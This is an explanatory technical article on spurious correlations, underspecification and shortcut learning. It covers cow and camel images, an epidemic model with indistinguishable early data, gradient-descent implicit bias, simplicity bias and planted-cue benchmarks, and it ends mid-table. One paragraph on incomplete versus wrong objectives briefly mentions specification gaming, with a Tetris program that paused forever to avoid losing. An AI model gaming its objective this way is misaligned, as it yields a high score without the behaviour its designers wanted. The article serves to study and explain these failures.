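# Underconstrained objectives and spurious correlations: why flexible models exploit training patterns that fail to generalise

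## What a training objective fixes and what it leaves open

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function that uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. An image classifier, for example, takes the pixels of a photograph and returns a label such as "cow". Developers collect correctly labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters in many small steps until the model's outputs match the labels, so nobody has to write the rule for recognising cows by hand. The training objective is the quantity that this procedure reduces (or increases, if it is a score). For a classifier, this is usually the average training error, which is how wrong the model is on each example, averaged over all the examples.

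A low training error is weak evidence on its own, since a model with enough parameters can memorise the examples. Developers therefore set aside a random part of the data before training and measure accuracy on it afterwards. A model that has only memorised its training photographs fails this held-out test. But the held-out photographs come from the same source and share the same peculiarities, so a rule that exploits one of those peculiarities passes as easily as the rule the developer wanted.

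### Cows on grass

Suppose a developer wants to tell cows from camels and collects 10,000 photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A model could classify the photographs by the shape of the animal or by the colour of the ground. Both rules have zero training error and score 100% on the held-out photographs. Their predictions differ only on photographs that break the pattern, such as one of a cow on a beach.

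In this example, the animal's shape is the core feature: it determines the right answer wherever the model is used. The link between green ground and the label "cow" is a spurious correlation, which holds in the training data but not everywhere the model is used. A decision rule that relies on such a link is a shortcut, and the move from pasture photographs to beach photographs is a distribution shift. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which uses cows and camels as a thought experiment, calls a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on what the model is for. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same point with birds. If the task were to sort the pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant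 feature and the bird would be the distraction. Labelled images alone are not enough to show which task the developer had in mind.

The survey also distinguishes spurious correlations that exist in the world from those introduced by sampling. Cows spend more time on grass than on beaches, so a larger random sample of cow photographs will show the same correlation. If a photographer's signature appears on all the waterbird pictures and none of the landbird pictures, the correlation is an accident of how the pictures were collected, and collecting them differently would remove it.

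The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial image tagger on three photographs of cows. The tagger labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For the two photographs of cows by the sea, its top five labels included no animal in one case and nothing closer to "cow" than "mammal" in the other. Three photographs only illustrate the problem, but the paper also measures it using images from camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. A classifier trained on images from ten locations misclassified 19% of new animal images from those locations and 41% from nine other locations in the same region. Cropping the images to the animal removed most of the background and lowered the errors to 8% and 20%. The error still more than doubled at new locations, so background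 is probably not the whole explanation. The cameras also differed in type and lighting.

In practice a spurious correlation is rarely perfect. Suppose 5% of the cows stand on sand and 5% of the camels on grass. The ground rule then gets 95% of the training photographs right and the shape rule 100%, so the objective favours shape. But a model with enough capacity (the range of functions it can represent) can also reach zero training error by following the ground rule for most photographs and memorising the exceptions. Large image networks have enough capacity to fit even random labels with zero training error, as Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) recall in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. A model that memorises the exceptions scores about 95% on held-out photographs, and the developer cannot tell from that score whether the photographs it gets wrong are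 blurred pictures or cows on sand.

Average error can be low even when a model gets almost every case in a small group wrong. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) therefore considers both the average error and the error on the group the model handles worst. In the example, cows on grass and camels on sand are the majority groups, cows on sand and camels on grass are the minority groups, and worst-group accuracy is close to zero. Computing worst-group accuracy requires a record of the ground as well as the animal.

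A model can score well on held-out data and still fail when an irrelevant property of its input changes. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) trained a model to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better at finding the lowest point of a function. Its inputs were statistics computed from sampled values of the function. Both algorithms use only the order of those values, so stretching or squeezing the scale while keeping the order changes neither how they search nor the right prediction. On the ordinary test problems the model reached an R² of 0.85, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. On the stretched versions it fell to 0.23. A model restricted to statistics that the stretching doesn't change scored 0.45 on both, so someone choosing by the ordinary test alone would have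 picked the model that fails on the stretched versions.

### The name "shortcut learning"

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, treat shortcut learning as a single subject. Researchers already knew many instances of it under other names, such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioner's face. The paper sorts decision rules into nested sets. Some of all possible rules fit the training data, some of those also pass a held-out test, and only some of those keep working on data of a different kind. Overfitted rules, including those that memorise the training data, fail the held-out test, while shortcuts pass it but fail on the different kind of data.

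Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple fully connected network on small images of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) each separate the two classes, so testing on images of the same kind cannot show which rule the network has learned. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, could not have learned this shortcut from the same data. The two networks differ in inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a training procedure prefer one solution among those that fit the data equally well.

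### Underspecification

The tie between rules has an exact form. Write L(f, P) for the expected error of a model f on examples from a source P, that is, its average over everything the source could produce and not only over the examples collected. Let m be the lowest value of L(f, P) that any model of the given type can reach, and let ε be a margin too small for anybody to care about. The near-optimal models are all those with

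L(f, P) ≤ m + ε.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models from this set. This matters when L(f, Q) varies widely among those models for some other source Q, such as a new hospital or a beach. In the cow example with the perfect correlation, the shape rule and the ground rule both have L(f, P) = 0. If Q contains only cows on sand and camels on grass, the shape rule still has zero error and the ground rule gets everything wrong. Drawing more photographs from P can't break a tie in L(f, P) between two models, because L(f, P) is already an average over the whole source.

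Underspecification is a property of the whole training procedure, including the data, the model type and the random seed, rather than of any single model it produces. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe it as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those that training enforces. They and their colleagues found such gaps in practice by training the same model repeatedly with different random seeds. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) traces the underlying observation, that many models can fit the same data equally well, to the statistician Leo Breiman, who named it the Rashomon effect in 2001.

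### Structural conflict

A model can also fail under distribution shift because the most accurate model on the training source has to use the spurious feature. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this structural conflict from underspecification, and an experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues shows why the distinction is needed. They gave images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 one label and images of 5 to 9 another. They then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. They also coloured each image red or green, making colour agree with the label 80% of the time in one data source and 90% in a second.

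When the two sources are pooled in equal parts, colour predicts the correct label 85% of the time. Where colour and digit point to different labels, colour is right in about 65% of cases. The most accurate rule on this data therefore follows colour and ignores the digit. Standard training produced roughly this rule, reaching 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on test data in which the researchers had reversed the colours. Choosing a different near-optimal model would not have helped, because every model that ignores colour scores well below the optimum on the training data.

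Minimising the average loss over the pooled data could not solve the problem, so Arjovsky and colleagues kept the two sources separate and penalised reliance on features whose link with the label changed between them. Accuracy fell to 70.8% on the training sources and rose to 66.9% on the reversed data. A network trained only on grey images got about 73% on both. Both methods lose some 14 to 17 points of accuracy on the training sources, but they produce a model that still works on the reversed data.

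A model can ignore the background without losing accuracy when the core feature is sufficient by itself. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that explanations based on partly informative core features don't account for why trained models rely on the background even when the object's shape fully determines the label. In such tasks, a model that ignores the background is already among the near-optimal ones. To select it, the developer needs an additional criterion, such as a test on cows photographed on sand, and D'Amour and colleagues expect that adding one won't reduce held-out accuracy.

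It can be hard to tell whether a model could ignore a spurious cue without losing accuracy on the training source. D'Amour and colleagues discuss the example of surgical ink in photographs of skin lesions. Doctors mark lesions that worry them, so ink predicts cancer. If the lesion's appearance is enough for the diagnosis, some model that ignores the ink is equally accurate, and the developer's task is to select it. If the ink reflects something the doctor knew that the photograph does not show, perhaps from feeling the lesion or from the patient's history, ignoring the ink reduces accuracy. The developer then has to decide to accept that loss.

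Formal definitions in the field divide along the same line, often without comment. Tanaka and colleagues define a spurious feature as one that, during training, carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks. Under this definition, grass would not be spurious in a dataset where shape alone determines the label. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) assumes the opposite case, in which core features are perfectly informative and spurious ones are not. Li and colleagues describe three complementary ways to define a shortcut: it fails under distribution shift, it has no causal link to the label, or it fails under tiny deliberate changes to the input. They observe that all three treat a shortcut as easy to learn and incorrect, but the field still lacks a unified formal definition. A theorem or remedy for "spurious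 features" may therefore apply to only one of the two problems.

### Two epidemics with the same beginning

D'Amour and colleagues also give an example small enough to work by hand, with two parameters in place of millions. The standard model of an epidemic divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. While nearly everybody is susceptible, each infected person infects β others per day. People stay infectious for D days on average, so a fraction 1/D of the infected recovers daily. With S and I for the susceptible and infected shares of the population, the infected share changes at the rate

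dI/dt = βSI − I/D.

Early on, S is close to 1, and I grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Case counts from the first weeks fix this difference and leave β and D themselves open. Here are two diseases that start out alike:

| | Short infection | Long infection |
|---|---|---|
| β, new infections per infected person per day | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| D, days infectious | 1 | 10 |
| Early growth rate, β − 1/D | 0.3 per day | 0.3 per day |
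| R = β × D, people infected by one case | 1.3 | 4 |
| Share infected at the peak | about 3% | about 40% |

If one person in 100,000 is infected at the start, about 66 are infected after two weeks in both models. Fitting the model to those two weeks therefore cannot distinguish between the two pairs of values, and which pair the procedure returns depends on incidental details such as the search's starting values.

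The futures differ because they depend on the product β × D, not on the difference. Infections stop rising when an infected person infects on average exactly one other, which happens once the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R. Dividing the equation for I by the one for S (dS/dt = −βSI) and integrating from the start of the outbreak gives I = 1 − S + (ln S)/R. Putting S = 1/R into this yields the infected share at the peak:

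1 − (1 + ln R)/R.

The peak is 0.029 for R = 1.3 and 0.403 for R = 4. A health service that planned for the smaller peak would face one about fourteen times as large if R were 4.

Epidemiologists face this difficulty when they fit models to early outbreak data. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* finds that early data quickly narrow the plausible parameters to combinations with the same growth rate, and that the height and timing of the peak become clearer only when infections begin to saturate. The absolute number of cases does not help much either. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* shows that reported cases grow at the same rate whatever fraction of infections the authorities detect, and that early data do not reveal that fraction.

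The same paper notes that once the recovery rate is known, β follows. If doctors observe that patients stay infectious for ten days, then β = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and the forecast is the 40% peak. The model fits the early counts as well as it did before. More precise counts from the same two weeks would only have given a more precise estimate of the 0.3. Choosing between the forecasts requires a different kind of information, which can be slow to arrive. *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1 wave in England* observes that the growth rate is easy to estimate from population counts, while estimating the typical time between one infection and the next generally requires data on individuals, often from infections within households.

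### Incomplete objectives and wrong ones

In the epidemic, as in the cow example with the perfect correlation, the objective is correct but incomplete. The labels are true and the model the developer wants achieves the best possible score, but so do other models. In specification gaming, by contrast, the objective gives its best score to behaviour that nobody wanted, as when a Tetris-playing program paused the game forever to avoid losing. Geirhos and colleagues count both as shortcut learning, and in both cases the designer can see a high score without getting the behaviour they wanted. But the remedies differ. When the objective is incomplete, the designer needs more information to choose among the top-scoring models. When it rewards the wrong thing, the wanted behaviour is not among the top scorers, so the designer has to change what earns the score. Structural conflict is closer to specification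 gaming than its true labels would suggest, because the model the developer wants also falls short of the best score.

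## Mathematical analyses of why training settles on a shortcut

An incomplete objective gives several models the same best score, but training returns only one of them. Researchers work out which one by studying models simple enough to solve on paper, mostly linear classifiers and networks with a single hidden layer. Most of these analyses assume that the core feature is sufficient by itself, which rules out structural conflict.

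### How gradient descent chooses among perfect solutions

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, whose sign is the predicted class. The correct label y is +1 or −1, and the margin of an example is y times its score, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. Training usually minimises the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest.

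The logistic loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches zero. Once the weights classify every training example correctly, doubling them all lowers the loss further, so they grow without limit. Predictions depend only on their direction, that is, on their relative sizes. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to the solution of a different problem:

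minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

Here w is the list of weights and ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares. An example's distance from the boundary between the classes is its margin divided by ‖w‖. The smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1 therefore put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example, which is why they are called the max-margin solution.

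The loss has no term for the size of the weights. The preference arises because each example contributes to the gradient with a strength of about e^−margin. Late in training, the examples with the smallest margins therefore supply almost all of the gradient, and the weights end up as a combination of those examples. With the squared loss, gradient descent that starts from zero weights similarly converges to the least-norm solution among those that fit the data exactly. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues covers linear models trained in small steps, and they stress that other optimisers, such as the widely used Adam, have a different bias. Convergence is also very slow. After t steps, the loss has fallen roughly as 1/t, but the gap to the max-margin direction has shrunk only as 1/log t.

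### A least-norm solution for 100 points

A small example shows how a preference for small weights can favour a shortcut. Take 100 training examples, 90 from the majority groups and 10 from the minority groups, with both labels equally common. Each example has

- a core feature, equal to 0.1 × y;
- a spurious feature, equal to y in the majority groups and −y in the minority groups;
- a private coordinate, equal to 1 for that example and 0 for all the others.

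The private coordinates stand for the details that let a large model recognise a single training photograph, such as its pattern of sensor noise. Putting weight on one of these coordinates amounts to memorising that photograph.

Call the core weight u and the spurious weight s. By symmetry, the least-norm solution gives every majority example a private weight of the same size a, and every minority example one of size b, each with the sign of the label. The margins are then 0.1u + s + a for the majority and 0.1u − s + b for the minority. Both must be at least 1, and the quantity to minimise is

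u² + s² + 90a² + 10b².

At the minimum every margin is exactly 1, and setting the derivatives to zero gives u = 9a + b and s = 90a − 10b. The solution is u ≈ 2.68, s ≈ 0.58, a ≈ 0.15 and b ≈ 1.31.

Each new example has a private coordinate that was absent from the training data, so that coordinate has zero weight and only the first two features affect the prediction. The margin is 0.27 + 0.58 = 0.85 for a new majority example and 0.27 − 0.58 = −0.31 for a new minority example, which the model therefore gets wrong. Training accuracy is 100%, held-out accuracy is 90% and worst-group accuracy is zero.

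| How the model fits all 100 examples | Core weight | Spurious weight | Sum of squared weights | Margin of a new minority example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature alone | 10 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Core feature plus memorising | 5 | 0 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Spurious feature plus memorising | 0 | 0.79 | 36.6 | −0.79 |
| All three (least norm) | 2.68 | 0.58 | 26.8 | −0.31 |

The core feature would be enough by itself, but it is small, so it would need a weight of 10. A weight of 0.58 on the spurious feature gives 90 examples more than half the margin they need. The model must then memorise the ten exceptions, which accounts for 17.2 of the 26.8 in the bottom row.

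With 50 examples on each side, the spurious weight raises half the margins and lowers the other half by the same amount. Then s = 50a − 50b = 0, the core weight is 5, and every new example has a margin of 0.5. With the 90/10 split, new minority examples would be classified correctly if the core feature were larger than about 0.15. If it were 1 instead of 0.1, the core weight would be 0.97 and the spurious weight 0.02. Increasing the number of examples to 1,000 in the same 90/10 proportions would also be enough to classify new minority examples correctly.

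The example simplifies a setting from *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020). An overparameterised model is one large enough to fit every training example exactly. In the paper's setting both features are noisy, the core feature more so. A model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise only the minority examples. One that relies on the core feature has to memorise the examples where noise has spoiled that feature, which make up a constant fraction of the whole dataset. The shortcut therefore requires less memorisation when the minority is rare.

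Sagawa and colleagues prove that with enough noise features to memorise with, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. The proof assumes that at most one training example in 2,001 comes from the minority groups and that the spurious feature has almost no noise. It also assumes that the core feature is only partly informative, so some of the reliance on the spurious feature could reflect structural conflict. The 100-point example shows that the mechanism doesn't need such conflict, as its core feature is noiseless. Sagawa and colleagues also point out that giving minority examples more weight in the loss does not change the max-margin solution, because the constraints require a margin of at least 1 for every example, whatever its weight. Their experiments on model size, with both images and simulated data, fit this account.

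The mechanism can also occur when a model has fewer parameters than training examples. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model with 300 weights on 1,000 examples. The core feature had size 1 and always matched the label. The spurious feature had size 10 and matched it 90% of the time, and the other 298 features were random noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the training loss was about 10⁻⁹, but accuracy was below 50% on test data where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. The model had used combinations of the noise features to fit the exceptions, the training examples where the spurious feature didn't match the label. For the max-margin solution, Puli and colleagues prove that this happens when the exceptions are few enough, the noise features numerous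 enough and the spurious feature large enough.

They propose training for equal margins instead of large ones. In their linear setting with fewer features than examples, a model with the same margin on every training example must rely on the core feature alone. Loss functions that push towards equal margins also reduced shortcut learning in their experiments on images and text. However, the guarantee depends on the number of features. In the 100-point example, every training margin already equals 1, but the spurious weight is still 0.58.

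### Geometric and statistical skews

The 100-point example relies on a weak core feature. Nagarajan and colleagues asked what could still go wrong when the core features are not weak. They defined an easy task by five conditions, each of which rules out one of the simpler explanations for failure. The core features determine the label completely, and their distribution is the same in training and in use. Given the label, the core and spurious features are independent. The spurious feature takes only two values in training, and it enters the input as a separate coordinate.

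The simplest task that meets all five conditions has only two features, a core feature equal to y and a spurious feature of ±1. The examples sit at the four corners of a square, so the max-margin boundary runs straight between the two labels and ignores the spurious feature, however strongly it correlates with the label. But a max-margin classifier failed on another task that meets the conditions, in which the core features came from images of handwritten digits and the researchers appended a "background colour" as one extra number. The stronger the correlation in training, the lower the classifier's accuracy when they reversed the colours.

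They trace the difference to how hard the images are to separate. When they fitted max-margin classifiers to the digit images alone, without the colour, the norm of the solution grew with the number of images. Write ‖w_all‖ for the norm needed to fit the whole training set using only core features, and ‖w_min‖ for the norm needed to fit only the minority examples. The minority is much smaller, so ‖w_min‖ is much smaller too, and this gap is the geometric skew. A classifier can exploit it by using the colour for the majority and the cheap solution w_min for the rest. With r = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ and a spurious feature of size 1, the spurious weight satisfies

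1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1.

The lower bound approaches 1 as the minority shrinks and r approaches 0, while the upper bound falls to 0 as the groups become equal and r approaches 1. The lower bound guarantees a positive weight only when r is below one quarter. In the 100-point example, if the private coordinates count as core features, the two norms are 3.0 and 7.1, so r is about 0.43 and the spurious weight of 0.58 lies within the bounds. The proof assumes that the norm grows with sample size, as observed in image data. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that larger samples contain more rare and difficult images, but they don't prove it.

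The second mechanism, the statistical skew, appears because nobody trains forever. Return to the square, and let the spurious feature match the label with probability p. For simplicity, use the loss e^−margin, which behaves like the logistic loss once margins are large. Starting from zero weights and moving in very small steps, the majority margin M = u + s and the minority margin m = u − s follow

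dM/dt = 2p e^−M and dm/dt = 2(1 − p) e^−m,

with the solutions M = ln(1 + 2pt) and m = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t). Half their difference is the spurious weight, which settles at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)). Half their sum is the core weight, which keeps growing, but only like ln t. For p = 0.9 the spurious weight levels off at about 1.1. It is 17% of the core weight at t = 1,000 and 8% at t = 1,000,000, so a thousand times more training only halves the model's relative reliance on the spurious feature.

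Early in training every example contributes equally to the gradient, so the spurious weight grows in proportion to 2p − 1, the excess of majority over minority examples. Later every example's contribution is small, and correcting the early mistake takes exponentially long. Adding examples from the same source does not help, because it leaves p unchanged. In this small case the model still classifies all four corners correctly. It fails only if the spurious feature is larger in use than in training, by a factor of about six at t = 1,000. Nagarajan and colleagues prove a similar rate for any easy task without geometric skew.

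To test for statistical skew in neural networks, they needed data without geometric skew. They made two copies of a set of images, added a cue that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other, and trained a network on both. They then duplicated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Duplicating examples doesn't change the max-margin solution, so any extra reliance on the cue must come from the training dynamics. Networks trained on the duplicated data were more vulnerable to changes in the cue, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

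Nagarajan and colleagues prove that linear models trained on easy tasks without either skew do not rely on the spurious feature. They expect further kinds of failure in deep networks and in harder tasks, and the other conditions on their list suggest several.

### Simplicity bias

In all these examples the core and spurious features are equally simple, because a model can use either with a single weight. Real core features, such as the shape of a cow, usually require a more complicated function of the pixels than the colour of the ground does. Neural networks tend to learn functions that are simple or quick to learn. This tendency is called simplicity bias, and researchers long cited it as a reason why large networks work so well on new data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines simplicity precisely and shows the harm that the bias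 can do.

They measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as accurately as possible using that feature. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece. Their "3-slab" feature, in which one class occupies the middle of the range and the other class both ends, needs two. A 5-slab feature, in which the classes alternate across five bands, needs four.

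Their theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. One input is a linear feature and another is a 3-slab feature. Either is enough to determine the label, and the other inputs are noise. After a fixed number of training steps, the network classifies new data almost perfectly. At that point, its weights on the linear feature are roughly √d times as large as those on the 3-slab feature, where d is the number of inputs. The 3-slab weights have barely moved from their random starting values. The result requires at least on the order of d² examples, a particular scale of starting weights, and output weights that stay fixed during training.

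The max-margin account does not explain why the network relies on the linear feature alone, since using both features would keep examples further from its boundary. Shah and colleagues prove that the network relies on the linear feature even when that feature has a much smaller margin than the other. Soudry and colleagues' theorem is about linear models, and the simplicity result shows that we cannot simply assume it applies to networks.

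The experiments go beyond the theorem's assumptions. Shah and colleagues measure what a trained network relies on by shuffling features across examples and checking whether its predictions change. With one linear feature and 249 slab features, all perfectly predictive, shuffling every slab feature left performance intact, while shuffling the linear one reduced it to chance. They also stacked handwritten digits on top of CIFAR-10 photographs, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% on the photographs when trained on them alone, so the networks could learn the harder feature.

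Networks can rely on a simple feature even when a more complex one would give higher held-out accuracy. Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear feature so that it could be right at most 95% of the time, and left the 7-slab features perfect. Networks trained on both reached about 95% test accuracy and ignored the slabs, although networks trained on the slabs alone reached 100%. A search over learning rate, batch size and two other settings did not change this.

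The difference in simplicity is unusually clear in these datasets. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that the spurious features in real data are the simple ones, but this is hard to test without a definition of simplicity that applies to natural images. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier work relied on partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They instead define the bias in terms of the network, which counts as simple if its output hardly changes when only a few directions of the input are kept.

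### Regularisation and test loss

Many developers add a penalty on large weights, called regularisation, because it tends to improve held-out performance. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, calculate how this penalty affects a model's reliance on spurious features in linear regression, which predicts a number rather than a class. The label depends only on the core features x and noise, but the spurious features z are correlated with x. Training minimises the squared error plus λ‖w‖², where w is the vector of weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

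They measure reliance by pairing the background of one photograph with the main object of another. If x̃ is a core feature from an unrelated example, the measure is

C = Cov(f(x̃, z), y),

the covariance between the model's output on the mixed input and the label of the photograph that supplied the background. If a truck in front of a blue sea still gets a score leaning towards "boat", C is positive. A model that ignores the background has C = 0.

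Without a penalty, and with more examples than features, C is zero on average. Least squares then recovers the true weights apart from errors due to label noise, and these errors aren't biased towards the background. A penalty favours spreading the weight over correlated features. Suppose there is one core and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the true weights are 1 and 0. With unlimited data and λ = 0.1, the fitted weights are about 0.81 and 0.14. The sum of squares falls from 1 to 0.67 with little loss of accuracy, and C is 0.11. C rises to 0.2 at λ = 0.6 and then declines, because a very strong penalty shrinks the whole output towards zero.

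Bombari and Mondelli derive a formula for C, and bounds on it, for high-dimensional data. One bound becomes looser as the spurious features become more predictable from the core features, and as the variance along the spurious features' dominant direction grows. They connect this variance with simplicity, since a plain blue background varies mostly along a few directions that are the same across photographs. When they weakened those dominant directions in the backgrounds of CIFAR-10 images of boats and trucks, the model relied less on the background.

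They also prove that test loss on data from the training source first falls as λ increases from zero, because the penalty suppresses noise, and later rises. The value of λ with the lowest test loss lies in the range where C is positive and still increasing. A developer who tunes the penalty on held-out data from that source will therefore choose a value that makes the model use the background. This result assumes Gaussian data, uncorrelated core features of equal variance, and many more examples than features.

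Setting λ to zero doesn't avoid the problem in large models. Bombari and Mondelli analyse a network whose hidden layer is random and fixed, and only the output weights train. When the network has far more hidden units than examples, its predictions approach those of a linear model with a positive penalty, even if the developer used none. The size of this effective penalty depends on the activation function, the curve each hidden unit applies to its input. With 400 core and 400 spurious input dimensions and 2,000 examples, the tanh function gave an effective penalty of about 0.05 and clear spurious reliance. A function closer to a straight line gave a penalty of about 0.005 and almost no spurious reliance. The main limitation of the analysis is this equivalence to a linear model, because a network with a fixed hidden layer cannot learn new features.

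### An XOR task with a linear shortcut

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that the spurious feature is learned faster than the core feature early in training, but only for a linearised network, an approximation in which the weights hardly move from their starting values. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse an ordinary two-layer ReLU network with both layers training at once, from its random initialisation to its errors on each group.

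Each input in the task is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label follows the exclusive-or (XOR) rule: it is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal. Neither number predicts the label without the other. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label except in a fraction λ of cases, the minority share. The remaining d − 3 numbers are random. A network with four hidden units can represent the XOR rule exactly, so it can rely on the core feature without losing accuracy. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a batch of examples. Every batch is new, so memorising the exceptions, which was essential to the 100-point example, plays no part.

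Training passes through three phases.

**Phase Ia** lasts only a few steps. Each hidden unit has an output weight and an input weight on the spurious feature, and at random initialisation their signs often differ. In those units the input weight flips sign, so every unit then pushes the prediction towards the label correlated with the spurious feature.

**In phase Ib** the spurious weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights can too, but the spurious feature is correlated with the label by itself, so its weights get a direct push. The corresponding push on the XOR weights is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the sign of the network's output almost always equals the third number.

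**Phase II** takes up most of the training. The majority examples now have large positive margins and contribute little to the gradient, so the spurious weights grow more slowly. The XOR weights also grow more slowly, because their growth is multiplied by about e^−γ, where γ is the average majority margin. This suppression gets stronger as γ rises.

The theorem applies when the minority share is well below 1/log d. With high probability, the network's accuracy after training is at least 1 − d^−C on the majority groups and at most d^−C on the minority groups, for a large constant C. As d grows, majority accuracy approaches 100% and minority accuracy approaches zero. Up to a small factor, training lasts as long as the network would need to learn XOR if the spurious feature were absent. In that sense, the network had enough data to learn the core feature, but the shortcut prevented it from doing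 so.

The theorem describes the network at the end of this training period and does not rule out that it would learn XOR later. Its condition is also hard to apply to a particular dataset, because "well below" 1/log d is defined only as d goes to infinity and the minority share shrinks towards zero. For d = 1,000, 1/log d is about 0.14, but the condition doesn't specify how far below 0.14 the minority share must be. The theorem also assumes small steps, small starting weights and very large batches.

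LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence for what happens when the minority share stays constant. The analysis of phases Ia and Ib still holds, so the network still learns the shortcut first. In phase II the spurious weights change at a rate proportional to

1 − λ − σ(γ), where σ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^−γ).

Here σ(γ) is the probability the network assigns to the label indicated by the spurious feature. Growth stops when this equals 1 − λ, the share of cases in which the feature predicts the label correctly. At that point the minority examples still produce errors, which learning XOR can reduce but changing the spurious weights cannot.

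In simulations with d = 100 and a large enough minority share, several hidden units began to learn the XOR rule after around 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. Some units specialised in XOR while others kept the spurious feature, so the network still retained the shortcut.

A simplified calculation for a single unit gives an idea of the delay. Once the spurious weight has settled at its equilibrium, the XOR weight grows exponentially at the rate

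R = 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ).

This is 0.40 for a minority share of 10%, 0.09 for 1% and 0.014 for 0.1%. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, it takes nearly five times as long to overtake the spurious weight at 1% as at 10%, and about 32 times as long at 0.1%. In this model, the XOR weight eventually overtakes the spurious weight for any positive minority share. LaBonte and Muthukumar have not proved this for a whole network, and they expect a proof to require new techniques. They note that discarding majority examples raises λ, which according to their analysis slows the early growth of the shortcut.

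The proof covers a two-layer network trained on binary inputs with one core feature and one spurious feature, but photographs contain many cues of different difficulty, and image networks have dozens of layers.

These proofs, like that of Soudry and colleagues, also depart from practice by assuming small steps, whereas developers often train with the largest steps that remain stable. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* reports that large steps can weaken a shortcut. In an experiment on coloured digits, the network's reliance on colour built up until a single large update reset it. The paper suggests that misclassified minority examples trigger these updates, which would give rare exceptions more influence than they have in the small-step theory.

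## Experiments that plant a misleading cue in the training data

Researchers test these predictions on full-sized networks by planting a misleading cue, such as the background of a photograph, in the training data. They decide how often the cue agrees with the label and record its value for every image. After training, they measure accuracy separately for the majority and minority groups. They can also vary the strength of the correlation or remove the cue from the test images to see how much of a failure is due to the cue.

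### Waterbirds and CelebA

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a standard dataset made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Each image is labelled "waterbird" or "landbird". In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear against an ocean or lake, and 95% of landbirds appear against a forest. In the test data, each type appears equally often on land and on water, so the combinations that are rare in training are numerous enough to measure.

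The same work also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with 162,770 training images. The task is to tell whether the person is blond, and the cue is gender. Gender and hair colour were already correlated in the photographs, so nobody had to plant the cue. Because the dataset records both attributes, researchers can measure accuracy by group in the same way.

| Dataset | Group | Share of training images |
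|---|---|---|
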